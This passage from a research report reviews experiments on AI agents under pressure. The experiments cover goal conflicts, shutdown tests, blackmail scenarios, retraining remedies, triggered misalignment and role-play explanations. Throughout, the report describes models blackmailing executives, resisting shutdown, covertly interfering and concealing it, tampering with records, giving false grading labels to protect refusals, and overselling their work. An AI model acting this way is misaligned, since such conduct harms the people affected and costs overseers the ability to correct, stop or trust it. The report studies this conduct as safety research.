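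The paper finds similar faults in research on scheming, which it says relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in words that assume intent, such as "pretending". Many studies in effect compare a model with perfect behavior. Summerfield and colleagues object that a system whose output is partly random will fall short of perfection even without a sinister cause.

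They also suspect that some results seem alarming because of the scenario used in the test. A model told both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down may sometimes keep answering. If a model told to recommend one dessert learns that another is better and wavers between them, nobody sees a threat to humanity, although the two experiments have the same form. The comparison suggests a control. If models waver equally often over desserts and over shutdown, the prospect of being shut down does not add to the wavering. That result would not make the behavior harmless, because an agent that disables an off switch to settle contradictory orders can no longer be stopped with that switch.

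They also objected that the 2025 blackmail study used a contrived scenario, and so showed little about how often blackmail would happen elsewhere. They recommended using control conditions and statistical models, and registering research plans in advance.

### Twelve features varied independently

The following year, other researchers at the same institute, Järviniemi and colleagues, published a study that adopted these recommendations. They tested 23 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 11 environments based on six underlying scenarios. In one, the agent filters spam and could discard a warning about an AI that has copied itself out of its system. In another, the agent reviews the work of copies of itself and could recommend releasing them even though they cheated.

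The researchers varied 12 features in each environment. They called six strategic because these should matter to an agent that works out whether misconduct would serve its goal.

| Strategic features | Other features |
|---|---|
| A goal stated in the system prompt | An instruction not to act against people's wishes |
| A conflict between that goal and what people now want | An instruction to act independently or to consult people |
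| A threat to replace or restrict an AI | Advice on how to reason about the task |
| Human review of the agent's actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the misconduct would achieve anything | The date on which the scenario takes place |
| Whether people can supposedly read the agent's reasoning | The name of the tag around its written reasoning |

For every run, a program set each feature at random, independently of the others. A goal conflict was therefore as likely in a run with a threat as in one without, so the effects of the two could be separated. For each feature, the runs without it served as the control. The researchers collected 628,653 runs, of which about 21% contained unsanctioned behavior. This rate can't be used to predict how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use, because they deliberately favored settings that produced more of it.

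To separate the effects, they fitted a logistic model, which adds up contributions on the log-odds scale of the earlier museum example:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

In this equation, p is the probability of unsanctioned behavior, b is the starting level for a given model in a given environment, and each c is the shift due to one feature's setting. A c of 0.69 doubles the odds, and a c of 0 leaves them unchanged.

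Suppose, using invented figures, that a goal conflict doubles the odds of misbehavior and an instruction to act independently multiplies them by 1.5. A model that misbehaves 2% of the time with neither feature would do so 3.9% of the time with the conflict and 5.8% with both. A model that starts at 40% would rise to 57% and then 67%. On the odds scale, the two models are equally sensitive to both features.

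The formula assumes that each feature multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the other features are. This may be wrong, for instance if a threat matters only when the agent also has a goal to protect. The researchers tested whether the usefulness of misconduct mattered more when the agent had a stated goal, had no oversight or received certain advice on reasoning, and found nothing significant. They did little further testing, so the study provides little evidence about combinations of pressures like the one in the blackmail scenario.

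### Why tuned scenarios mislead

Reworking the scenarios took about a dozen attempts in some cases. This complicates any later comparison, because a scenario adjusted until it produces misbehavior will tend to produce less of it after almost any change.

Suppose that a threat of replacement has no effect at all on a certain model, and that its behavior depends on accidents of wording. With nine wordings out of ten it misbehaves in 2% of runs, and with the tenth in 40%, for an average of 5.8%. A researcher writes one version of the scenario after another, all with a threat in them, until one reaches 40%. Then the researcher removes the threat to create a control. Removing several paragraphs also alters the wording. If there is an even chance that this destroys whatever made the scenario work, so that the model responds as it would to a randomly chosen wording, the expected rate without the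 threat is

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5.8% = 22.9%.

With the threat removed, the rate falls from 40% to 23%, and the odds fall by more than half. Removing several paragraphs about the office party would have had the same effect, so the drop is not evidence that the model wanted to survive. Statisticians call this kind of drop regression to the mean. Running the two versions thousands of times would not help, because it would confirm that the difference between them is real without showing that the threat caused it.

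Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing their revisions on randomly chosen settings and models. A lucky wording could then turn up in a version with or without a threat, and if both were equally likely, the bias would cancel out on average. But they used some settings more often than others to get more misconduct to study. Goal conflicts appeared in 75% of runs and stated goals in 89%. In the invented example, a 75–25 split would leave 8.5 points of the spurious 17-point difference, and an 89–11 split would leave about 13. The researchers acknowledge this bias but doubt that it is a major limitation.

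### Goals mattered more than threats

Strategic and other features were about equally important. The researchers measured how much each group improved the logistic model's predictions, averaging the improvement when the group was added first and when it was added second. The strategic features contributed slightly more than half, and for most models their share was between 30% and 70%. The researchers are rightly unsure what to conclude, because a more dramatic threat or a milder instruction would have changed the figure, as with the shares of variance discussed earlier.

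The effects of single features are more informative. The largest came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions not to do what people would disapprove of, and instructions about acting independently. Across all combinations of model and environment, stated goals and goal conflicts raised the rate of unsanctioned behavior in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect. Threats had a less consistent effect.

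Tuning is unlikely to be the main reason for this difference. Threats appeared in 75% of runs, the same share as goal conflicts, so the bias from tuning should have inflated both. The result fits a tendency to protect whatever goal the prompt gives the model, and it is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that these models misbehave mainly to save themselves. That is more worrying for the hospital in the earlier example, because its purchasing agent faces no threat but has just been overruled.

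Whether the misconduct would work made little difference. In some runs, the user was due to meet an email's recipient later that day, so an agent could not keep the information from the recipient by failing to send the email. An agent that weighed consequences should have no reason to misbehave in such runs. Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effect as some evidence that the models respond more to the prominent elements of the story than to the consequences of their acts. They add that they don't know whether the models noticed these details, which were often subtle, while the conflicts and threats filled several paragraphs.

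The results are also evidence against the view that a prompt can make a model do anything. The scenario's date, the name of the reasoning tag and small changes in the wording of the user's request had little effect. More irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and had little effect on Google's. The features that made a large and consistent difference were mostly ones a person would also consider relevant.

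How much each model misbehaved still depended heavily on the environment. GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behavior in ten of the 11 environments but had a rate of 30% in the other, where the agent compiles a review and should point out a mistaken automated decision. A broad trait would not normally produce this pattern, but confusion about the task might, and the researchers believe such confusion explains some of the cases in that environment.

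### When the misconduct is a question

Goal conflict had an especially large effect on the three Claude 4.5 models, which looked like part of a trend of more capable models being more sensitive to it. The researchers traced much of this effect to one environment. In it, a company has just decided which chips to buy, and the order goes out the next morning. A senior director asks the AI assistant to send an email arguing for the other supplier. If the assistant doesn't send the email, the run counts as unsanctioned behavior.

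The Claude 4.5 models practically always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the director questions first when there was one. In one long piece of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledges that the director has the authority to raise the matter. It also notes that it was instructed to be wary of harming the company's interests, and that reopening the decision could cost the company tens of millions of dollars. At one point it leans toward telling him its concerns and asking for clarification. The researchers consider this reasoning defensible. A stronger tension between instructions is a good reason to check before acting, so the large effect need not come from any wish to sabotage the director.

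A skeptic could point out that a delay until morning has the same result as a refusal. In the version Sonnet 4.5 was reasoning about, the model noticed that the director's choice of chips would also have led the company to withdraw its own AI product. The delay alone can't show whether the model was being careful or obstructive. To find out, researchers could have the director answer the question and tell the assistant to go ahead, since a careful assistant would then send the email.

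The chip purchase was one of four environments in which the researchers thought the misconduct was open to dispute. In another, many models recommended releasing copies of themselves without reading all the evidence that the copies had cheated. When the researchers left out all four, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models and hardly changed in the rest. The apparent trend toward greater sensitivity therefore comes largely from cases with a benign interpretation. Where goals had a clear effect, they still tended to raise the rate of misconduct, as consistently as before.

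The study answers part of the institute's earlier criticism. It has control conditions, a preregistered plan and an explicit measure of uncertainty, and it avoids describing behavior in terms of motives. But it does not supply the missing theory. Järviniemi and colleagues say they did not manage to specify what the models believe about their situation or what they are trying to achieve, and without that, nobody can say for certain whether a response to a goal conflict is scheming. The study also still uses environments that the researchers adjusted to produce misconduct.

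### Shutdown tests and ambiguous instructions

The same question of motive came up in a dispute over whether models resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the experiment behind the dispute. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems, with a command that fetched the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

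Those rates could reflect a drive for self-preservation or the models' instruction to finish the problems, since the prompt didn't specify whether finishing or shutting down took priority. To measure the effect of this ambiguity, other versions of the test changed only the instructions. With an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt included an explanation that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

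Besides giving shutdown priority, a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, which was to keep requesting the next problem. The models then showed no resistance, even when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, the condition most likely to provoke a model that valued its own survival. The team did not test Grok 4, so it is unknown whether the same wording would have eliminated its remaining resistance.

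Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reason for it are clear. It used a single task with nothing serious at stake, and most of the resistance that remained after clarification came from one of the 13 models. Defenders of the original interpretation can reply that a model may obey an emphatic order and still have a reason to avoid shutdown. It may have recognized that staying on would help it finish the task but given the order more weight. On this account, a clearer prompt hides the tendency without removing it, much as shyness masked the friendliness of the man in Doris's example.

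Both sides accept that some models, when given a task and a request to shut down but not told which takes priority, put the task first. That is a standing fact about those models, whether the cause is ambiguity in the instructions or reasoning about what the task requires. The two sides disagree about whether the same tendency would appear without an assigned task, or despite clear instructions. The DeepMind results count against a strong drive of that kind in the three models tested. They are less reassuring about ordinary use, because few people who deploy an agent will think to rank its instructions for every conflict it could meet.

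### Offering the agent a legitimate way out

A person who disagrees with an order can usually complain, ask for a second opinion or refuse. Many staged scenarios remove these options, so their results may show what a model does as a last resort. If so, giving the model a legitimate way to object should sharply reduce misbehavior.

These experiments test this idea only indirectly. Järviniemi and colleagues told some agents to consult people when they were unsure, and others to solve problems on their own. These instructions had some of the largest effects in the study, usually in the expected direction. But an agent told to consult people also learns how much authority it has, so the effect may not come from having an outlet. Instructions to consult appeared in only 10% of runs and instructions to work independently in 70%, so tuning may have exaggerated the difference. In the chip-buying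 environment, stopping to ask could itself count as misconduct.

In Sehwag and colleagues' benchmark, agents could declare that they were giving up on the task, and GPT-4o did so in about half of the rounds. But giving up only triggered the next, more urgent message, and GPT-4o still used the harmful tool in 46.1% of tasks. Milgram's participants, by contrast, could end the session by persistently refusing. A benchmark that ended the run when the agent first gave up would measure how many agents refuse when refusal works, which is closer to the choice they would have in a well-run company.

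A more direct test would compare two versions of the blackmail scenario that differ only in whether the agent can send its objection to a manager who has promised to read it and has the power to delay the shutdown. If blackmail almost disappears when the agent has this option, the disposition is conditional on having no other recourse, and a company can greatly reduce the risk by providing one. If the agent sends the objection and blackmails the executive anyway, or does so after the manager turns it down, the company would have to rely on limiting what the agent can access.

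## Experiments that compare and retrain models under the same pressure

Changing the pressure on a model shows what the model responds to, but not why it responds that way. To investigate the cause, researchers can keep the scenario fixed and change the model. If the rate of misbehavior then changes by more than chance would explain, something in the model must be responsible for the difference. This is the comparison down one column of the earlier table of models and situations.

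Testing models in one situation cannot show how broad the disposition behind the misbehavior is. If retraining lowers a model's blackmail rate from 50% to zero, the model may have become generally reluctant to coerce people, or it may have learned only not to blackmail executives over affairs. To tell these apart, researchers have to train on one kind of situation and test on another. If the effect extends to less similar situations, the training changed a broader disposition.

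Retraining also gives a cleaner comparison than testing different companies' models, which differ in size, pretraining text and most of their post-training. With retraining, researchers can compare two copies of one model that differ only in the examples they added.

### Training on near-copies of the test

After the 2025 blackmail results, Anthropic's researchers tried the most direct remedy, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behavior in similar situations. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like the tests, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They collected responses and trained the model on about 10,000 in which the AI did not use the unethical option. Its average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15% across three staged scenarios, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone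 for a crime.

That is a small improvement from 10,000 examples of the right behavior in nearly the same situation. The researchers then temporarily added a description to the system prompt of an AI that opposes deception and argues openly against rules it finds unjust but leaves the final decision to humans. They generated new responses with this description in place and removed it before training, so that the model would learn to respond that way without it. With the best version of the description, the rate fell to about 3%.

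In both sets of examples, the AI did not take the bait, but its reasons differed between the sets. In one example from the first set, an AI that inspects boat propellers notes that staff have suggested sabotaging a rival system, then considers what the situation means for its goals. In one from the second, an AI thinks its performance measure is unfair, but decides that altering the figures would be falsification and plans to object openly. The number of examples does not explain the gap in results, because the results changed little when the researchers cut every set to 8,000 examples. If training only linked a type of situation to an act, the two sets should have worked about equally well.

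### From giving advice to acting

Anthropic's most efficient training set hardly resembled the tests. In its conversations, a user must decide whether to pursue a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. Three million tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests, which had reduced the misbehavior rate to about 1%.

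The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. When the researchers skipped that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs, only slightly below the original 22%.

Anthropic published some of the retrained model's reasoning in the blackmail scenario. The model still lists blackmail first among its options but rejects it as coercion. It then works through several milder options and accepts the shutdown because the company's leaders approved it through a proper process. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model judges blackmail rather than whether the option comes up.

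Another experiment started earlier in training, with a pretrained model. The researchers trained it on documents discussing Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it some ordinary chat training. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than 22% because it covers blackmail alone, in a model with much less post-training.) The stories were not about blackmail, and many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in ordinary difficult conversations. The odds of blackmail fell about eightfold, roughly the same as the effect of renaming the harmful tool for o4-mini.

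If a disposition is standing, further training should not quickly erase it. Anthropic tested this by putting four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning, a phase of training that rewards good responses. The versions that started out better behaved remained better behaved than the others throughout.

### The same examples with different reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used a toy experiment to show how reasons can affect what a model learns. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After both stages, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art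 and transportation, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on politics.

An observer who discussed only cheese with the two models could not have told them apart. Similarly, two models that both refrain from blackmail in one scenario may have different dispositions that lead them to behave differently in others.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agents that learn they may be replaced. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models first on documents explaining why fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and then on ordinary chat examples. The average rate of harmful action fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to this reduction. The result extends Anthropic's finding to another company's models, but it is not an independent replication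 because the research teams overlap.

Models that had learned bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful act, and explaining the rules made this less common. In one Qwen model, the rate of such reasoning was 20%. It fell to 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and to 2% when they instead added the reasons behind the rules. The other Qwen model came close to zero without documents when it was trained on enough chat examples that included written reasoning.

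### A result that did not carry over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, gives reason not to expect too much from training on documents about AI behavior. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents in which AIs behaved well, another on 230,000 in which AIs behaved badly, and the third on neither set. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

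On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three versions scored in the expected order. The differences shrank on tests less closely related to the documents. In most chat tests, the two versions trained on documents behaved about equally well, and in agent tests all three were indistinguishable on average.

Blackmail was a partial exception. The version trained on documents about good AIs blackmailed less than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, but both blackmailed considerably less than the version trained on neither. Training on documents about misbehaving AIs therefore seems to have reduced blackmail, which is hard to explain if a model simply imitates the AIs in its training documents. OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may have made questions of good AI conduct more prominent to the model.

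The two companies' results may be compatible because their training differed. Anthropic used documents that explained principles, followed by conversations or reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI used stories and articles about particular scenarios and deliberately left out safety training. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that documents had much less effect without matching examples, but nobody has isolated why one method changed behavior broadly and a seemingly similar one did not.

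### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved

Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but Anthropic found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from those scenarios.

The near-copies seem to have given Sonnet 4.5 a narrow disposition to behave well in scenarios of that form, without changing its behavior much elsewhere. If so, its blackmail score is weak evidence of how it behaves in general. The same caution applies to Haiku 4.5, the first model in Anthropic's run of perfect scores.

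Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own. The experimental versions of Sonnet 4 are better evidence because they differed only in the added data. Anthropic ran them through a broader automated assessment for many kinds of misconduct. Training on near-copies did not improve the results, even with 85 million tokens, and the version trained on advice did best.

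A model that gets a perfect score on blackmail tests after broader training may still have milder faults. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overselling their work and inventing excuses for stopping early. The evidence is mostly one user's experience, and the author finds it hard to tell whether the models believe the excuses.

### Narrow triggers and broad misconduct

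Training can also confine a bad disposition to particular circumstances. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were normal and 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or malicious answers to standard test questions. It also behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

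The researchers found a larger effect with the insecure code from earlier experiments. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of one part insecure code and four parts ordinary helpful conversation. The resulting model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked it to format its answers like code.

The misconduct extended well beyond recipes and code, but its trigger was narrow. A disposition can therefore be broad in the range of situations that bring it out or in the range of acts it leads to, and one does not imply the other. The trigger, a fishing trip, also involved no pressure, so a developer who tested such a model only with threats and deadlines would probably miss it.

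Further training weakened the disposition considerably. After the researchers trained a model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation, misaligned answers fell to 0.41% with the coding prompt. That was far below 22%, but still about ten times the rate without that prompt. Researchers had deliberately trained these models on bad examples, so the results show that such dispositions are possible, not that Claude or Gemini has one.

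### Differences between companies' models

Models from different developers also differ in their general priorities. In an October 2025 study, Anthropic posed more than 300,000 questions that forced models from four companies to trade one value against another, and each model had a distinct pattern of preferences. Models also differed widely in how they acted in the July 2026 report by Lynch and colleagues. For selected models, the table shows how many of 20 runs involved unauthorized intervention in the AI laboratory scenario, and how many of 20 involved tampering with records for the founder in the fraud scenario.

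| Model | Intervened in the laboratory | Tampered with records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 |

The interventions include those the model openly reported to the team. Lynch and colleagues call Grok 4.3's rate the lowest, although their count for Opus 4.7 is lower, and 20 runs are too few to tell the two apart. The 95% interval is about 76% to 99% for Gemini and about 5% to 36% for Grok, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap between them. In this version of the scenario, the gap comes from some difference between the models.

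Tampering at the founder's request is harmful compliance, which is outside this report's subject, but it helps show how the models might differ. If some models had a stronger general tendency to misbehave, the same models should have high numbers in both columns. If models differed mainly in obedience, those that seldom overrode the laboratory's leaders should have tampered most often. Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4 fit the second pattern, but Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had low numbers in both columns. The correlation across the 12 models in both scenarios is only about −0.14, so neither a general tendency to misbehave nor general obedience explains much of the difference between models.

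The pattern reversed again in a third test, in which models graded transcripts of another AI refusing an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was that the AI had not complied, but the researchers told the graders in the prompt that this label would be used to train such refusals away. Claude Opus 4.7, which intervened least in the laboratory, gave the wrong label 83.3% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which intervened most, did so 1.1% of the time. When the researchers reversed the stated use of the labels, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, Opus 4.8's error rate dropped from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so misreading them cannot explain the errors.

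The researchers also ran the grading test with an option to decline, which gave the models an acceptable way to object. With this option, false labels fell from 85.6% to 4.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and from 82.2% to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Lynch and colleagues' warning about their search applies to all of these comparisons. They developed the laboratory scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and much of the fraud scenario against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. For the grading test, they chose refusals motivated by causes that Claude models tend to care about, and the refusing AI was always a Claude model.

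The warning applies less to Opus 4.5's low rates, because the researchers tried hard to make that model fail. It still tampered with records in only two runs and never interfered covertly in the laboratory, which is better evidence of restraint than a low rate from a model they had not targeted.

Some evidence suggests that Gemini's covert interference isn't limited to the laboratory scenario. The model again took unauthorized steps and concealed them in a simulated security job, where people were considering limits on its autonomy, and in another scenario, where an operator wanted to shut it down. But Lynch and colleagues selected these runs as illustrations and don't report how often the behavior occurred.

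### Character as an internal variable

One explanation for such patterns is that training instills an internal disposition that influences a model's behavior on many tasks. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* develops this idea and calls the disposition character. A latent variable is a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly but infer from its effects, as psychologists infer intelligence from test scores. The paper distinguishes character from a persona, which is what a particular prompt brings out. A model with a bad character can therefore behave well as long as nothing activates that character.

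To test this, the researchers trained two small models on questions about health, careers and car maintenance. The answers in each training set displayed a single trait, such as malice, flattery or confident invention. Models trained in one field also showed the trait in the other two, though malice carried over less strongly than flattery and invention. The researchers trained other copies on answers that were wrong but not malicious. These copies did worse on tests of general knowledge and showed almost no malice, whereas the malicious copies kept their knowledge. Malice therefore did not arise simply from learning false things.

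The researchers also made the trait conditional by training the model on 500 malicious answers that followed a trigger phrase and 500 good answers that did not. The model then showed the trait strongly after the phrase and hardly at all without it. Measurements of the model's internal activity rose and fell with the trait.

These results come from two models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate examples without reinforcement learning. The internal measurements are correlations, so they do not show that the activity caused the behavior. The researchers also gave the models this character on purpose, so the results do not show whether ordinary training leaves a similar variable in a commercial agent.

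*From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) provides some of the missing causal evidence, though for ordinary personality traits rather than misconduct. The researchers searched one small model for patterns of internal activity that distinguished, for example, conscientious from careless responses to the same situation. One such pattern appeared in 347 of 500 conscientious responses and 31 of 500 careless ones. After they reworded all the responses, the counts were 349 and 20, so the pattern did not depend on particular words.

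The researchers then strengthened or weakened the pattern while the model gave advice about a different set of situations. The advice shifted toward or away from the trait and remained coherent. This shows that a single internal pattern can affect behavior across many situations, but not that the pattern's strength stays steady when nobody interferes. A stressful email might change it just as the researchers did, in which case the situation would control the pattern even though it is internal to the model.

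### Systematic failure and noise

Some misbehavior may reflect no stable tendency toward any particular outcome. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

The researchers use "incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. The error is all bias when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance when its answer changes on each attempt.

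For a single act that a model should never commit, the formula becomes simple. If the model commits it in a proportion p of runs, and each run counts as 0 or 1, then

p = p² + p(1 − p)

and the incoherence is 1 − p. At the 96% reported for Claude Opus 4, only 4% of the error is random. At a rate of 3%, 97% of it is.

Incoherence adds nothing to the misbehavior rate in a single scenario, but it is informative across many. Suppose one model misbehaves every time in three scenarios out of 100 and never in the others, while a second misbehaves in 3% of runs in all 100. Both average 3%. The first model has a narrow conditional disposition, and its incoherence is zero because its behavior is perfectly predictable once someone knows the trigger. The second model's incoherence is 97%, and knowing which scenario it is in would not help anyone predict its failures.

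Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and found that it increased as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This may be partly because models reason longer about harder problems, but longer answers to the same science question were also less consistent. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but often less consistent on the hardest ones. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable in the data.

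The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence about agents under pressure is indirect. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect bias to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, the case that worries people most. They also tested safety with questions about what a model would choose, without letting it act.

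How random a failure looks depends on how researchers describe it. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs, but its conduct varied a good deal from run to run. It used several technical methods and hid its interference in only 11 runs. If researchers score whether it hid what it did, 45% of its error is random, compared with only 5% if they score whether it intervened at all.

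### Trained responses or a broad trait

A situationist can accept all of these results and still deny that they reveal character. On this view, training produces responses tied to types of situation, much like Doris's local traits, and retraining replaces one response with another. This description fits Sonnet 4.5 well. It also fits the fishing trip, OpenAI's fading effects, and the way Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 each did badly in one scenario and much better in another.

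The advice experiment is harder to explain this way. The model was trained on chats in which it answered users who had a dilemma, then tested in a scenario where it had the dilemma itself and could send email. The two settings have little in common except that someone could reach a reasonable goal by doing wrong. A situationist could count both as one type of situation, but that type would also include many other situations, such as that of a purchasing agent whose superior has overruled it. A local trait that covers so many situations predicts nearly the same behavior as a broad one.

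The training on advice gave Claude a fairly general restraint, but this does not show that the earlier blackmail came from a general readiness to coerce. A course in ethics might stop an employee from padding expense claims even if that was the only dishonest thing the employee ever did.

Anthropic's own diagnosis suggests a missing disposition. To test whether post-training had accidentally rewarded the misbehavior, its researchers ran a reduced version of that training on a smaller model. Misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off, so the training did not seem to be teaching it. They concluded that safety training, which consisted mostly of chat, did not cover some situations, and that in those the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in stories.

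A further experiment added descriptions of tools to chat exercises where the tools were of no use, and made the system prompts more varied. Misbehavior in the staged scenarios then fell faster during training. The model's restraint had apparently depended partly on the situation looking like an ordinary chat. If so, Claude Opus 4 had a good disposition, but one that held only in a narrow range of situations. Similar failures could then occur wherever an agent's work looks unlike its safety training, even if nobody threatens to replace the agent.

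## Whether the model takes the situation as real

Both explanations assume that an agent responds to the pressure described in its prompt and emails. But a model that blackmails an executive might instead be continuing a story in which blackmail is the obvious next event, or it might have recognized a test and be doing what it thinks the test requires.

Both rival explanations start from the scenario looking artificial, but they have different implications. A model that follows the plot should behave well in a scene that calls for good behavior, however much it stands to lose. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it behaves when nobody is grading.

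### The story explanation

Anthropic favors the story explanation for its own Claude 4 models. The argument has four premises:

1. Pretraining text includes a great deal of science fiction, and many of its AIs behave badly.
2. Post-training taught Claude to behave well mostly in ordinary chats, without tools.
3. In situations that post-training does not cover, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect.
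4. The blackmail scenario reads like the opening of a dramatic story about an AI, so the model continues it the way such stories usually go.

The most direct evidence that models fall back in this way comes from an experiment that varied the name of the AI in a scenario. The scenario gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had a random name, but still did so at a high rate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that safety training had attached good behavior to a character called Claude. On this interpretation, the model was playing some other AI when it had another name, and what it knew about other AIs came from pretraining.

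An agent's name should not affect its behavior if it only weighs incentives or if it has a settled readiness to sabotage, so simple versions of both explanations have difficulty accounting for the result. The name may also explain some of Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate in the 2025 scenario, where every model played an AI called Alex, though the name test used a different model and scenario. The model's own name may also act as a reminder of the rules Anthropic has taught it, which would not require the model to be following a story.

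After training on documents about Claude's constitution, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic takes it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character.

The premise about science fiction has the weakest support. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic attributed the misbehavior primarily to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Its experiments do show that what a model has read about AIs affects its behavior, since stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail in retrained models. But a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The model could have got the idea of blackmail from stories about human employees who are about to lose their jobs,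 and many stories about kind AIs would have helped then too. OpenAI found that documents about misbehaving AIs also reduced blackmail, which counts against the simplest version of the premise. A proper test would remove portrayals of hostile AIs from the pretraining text and compare the resulting model with an ordinary one.

The control runs in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* left out the threat and the goal conflict but kept the sensitive personal information, and none of the models blackmailed anyone. The secret alone was therefore not enough to make the models act out a blackmail story. A defender of the story explanation can reasonably answer that such a story also needs a motive. But this makes the explanation hard to distinguish from the situational one, because a believable story gives its characters the same motives that would move a real agent.

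Researchers can tell whether a model is responding to the incentives or to the drama of the story only if they change one and leave the other alone. Changing the name alters the drama but not the incentives. Järviniemi and colleagues changed the incentives instead, by varying whether the misconduct would achieve anything. The small effect they found fits a model that follows the prominent elements of a story.

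### Whether playing a part is a disposition

If the story explanation is right, one could dismiss the blackmail as role-play. On this view, the model tends to play whatever role a scenario suggests, and it resorted to blackmail because researchers wrote it the role of a blackmailer, not because it wanted to coerce anyone.

However, the habit of predicting what comes next in a text is itself a conditional disposition, since training produced it and the model brings it to every prompt. The executive receives the threatening email even if the model took the exchange for fiction. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a similar point in an online exchange about the 2025 study. He thought much of the behavior almost certainly came from the model predicting what would come next in such a text, but added that this is true of everything a model does. He also asked how sure anyone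 could be that models never take normal use for fiction. Real office work can also involve a deadline, a resentful colleague and an indiscreet email.

On the other hand, the habit of playing whatever part a scene suggests has no particular aim. An actor who plays a villain one week and a loyal friend the next is disposed to follow scripts. It would be a mistake to conclude from the first role that he is disposed to treachery, and calling the model disposed to blackmail would be a similar mistake. Explaining outputs by this habit is also empty unless someone can say in advance which scenes suggest which parts, because almost any output can count as the part the scene suggested.

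Unlike actors, who know when they are performing, an agent with a working email account gets no signal that the situation is real. The habit of playing a role is dangerous because it continues when the agent can send real emails.

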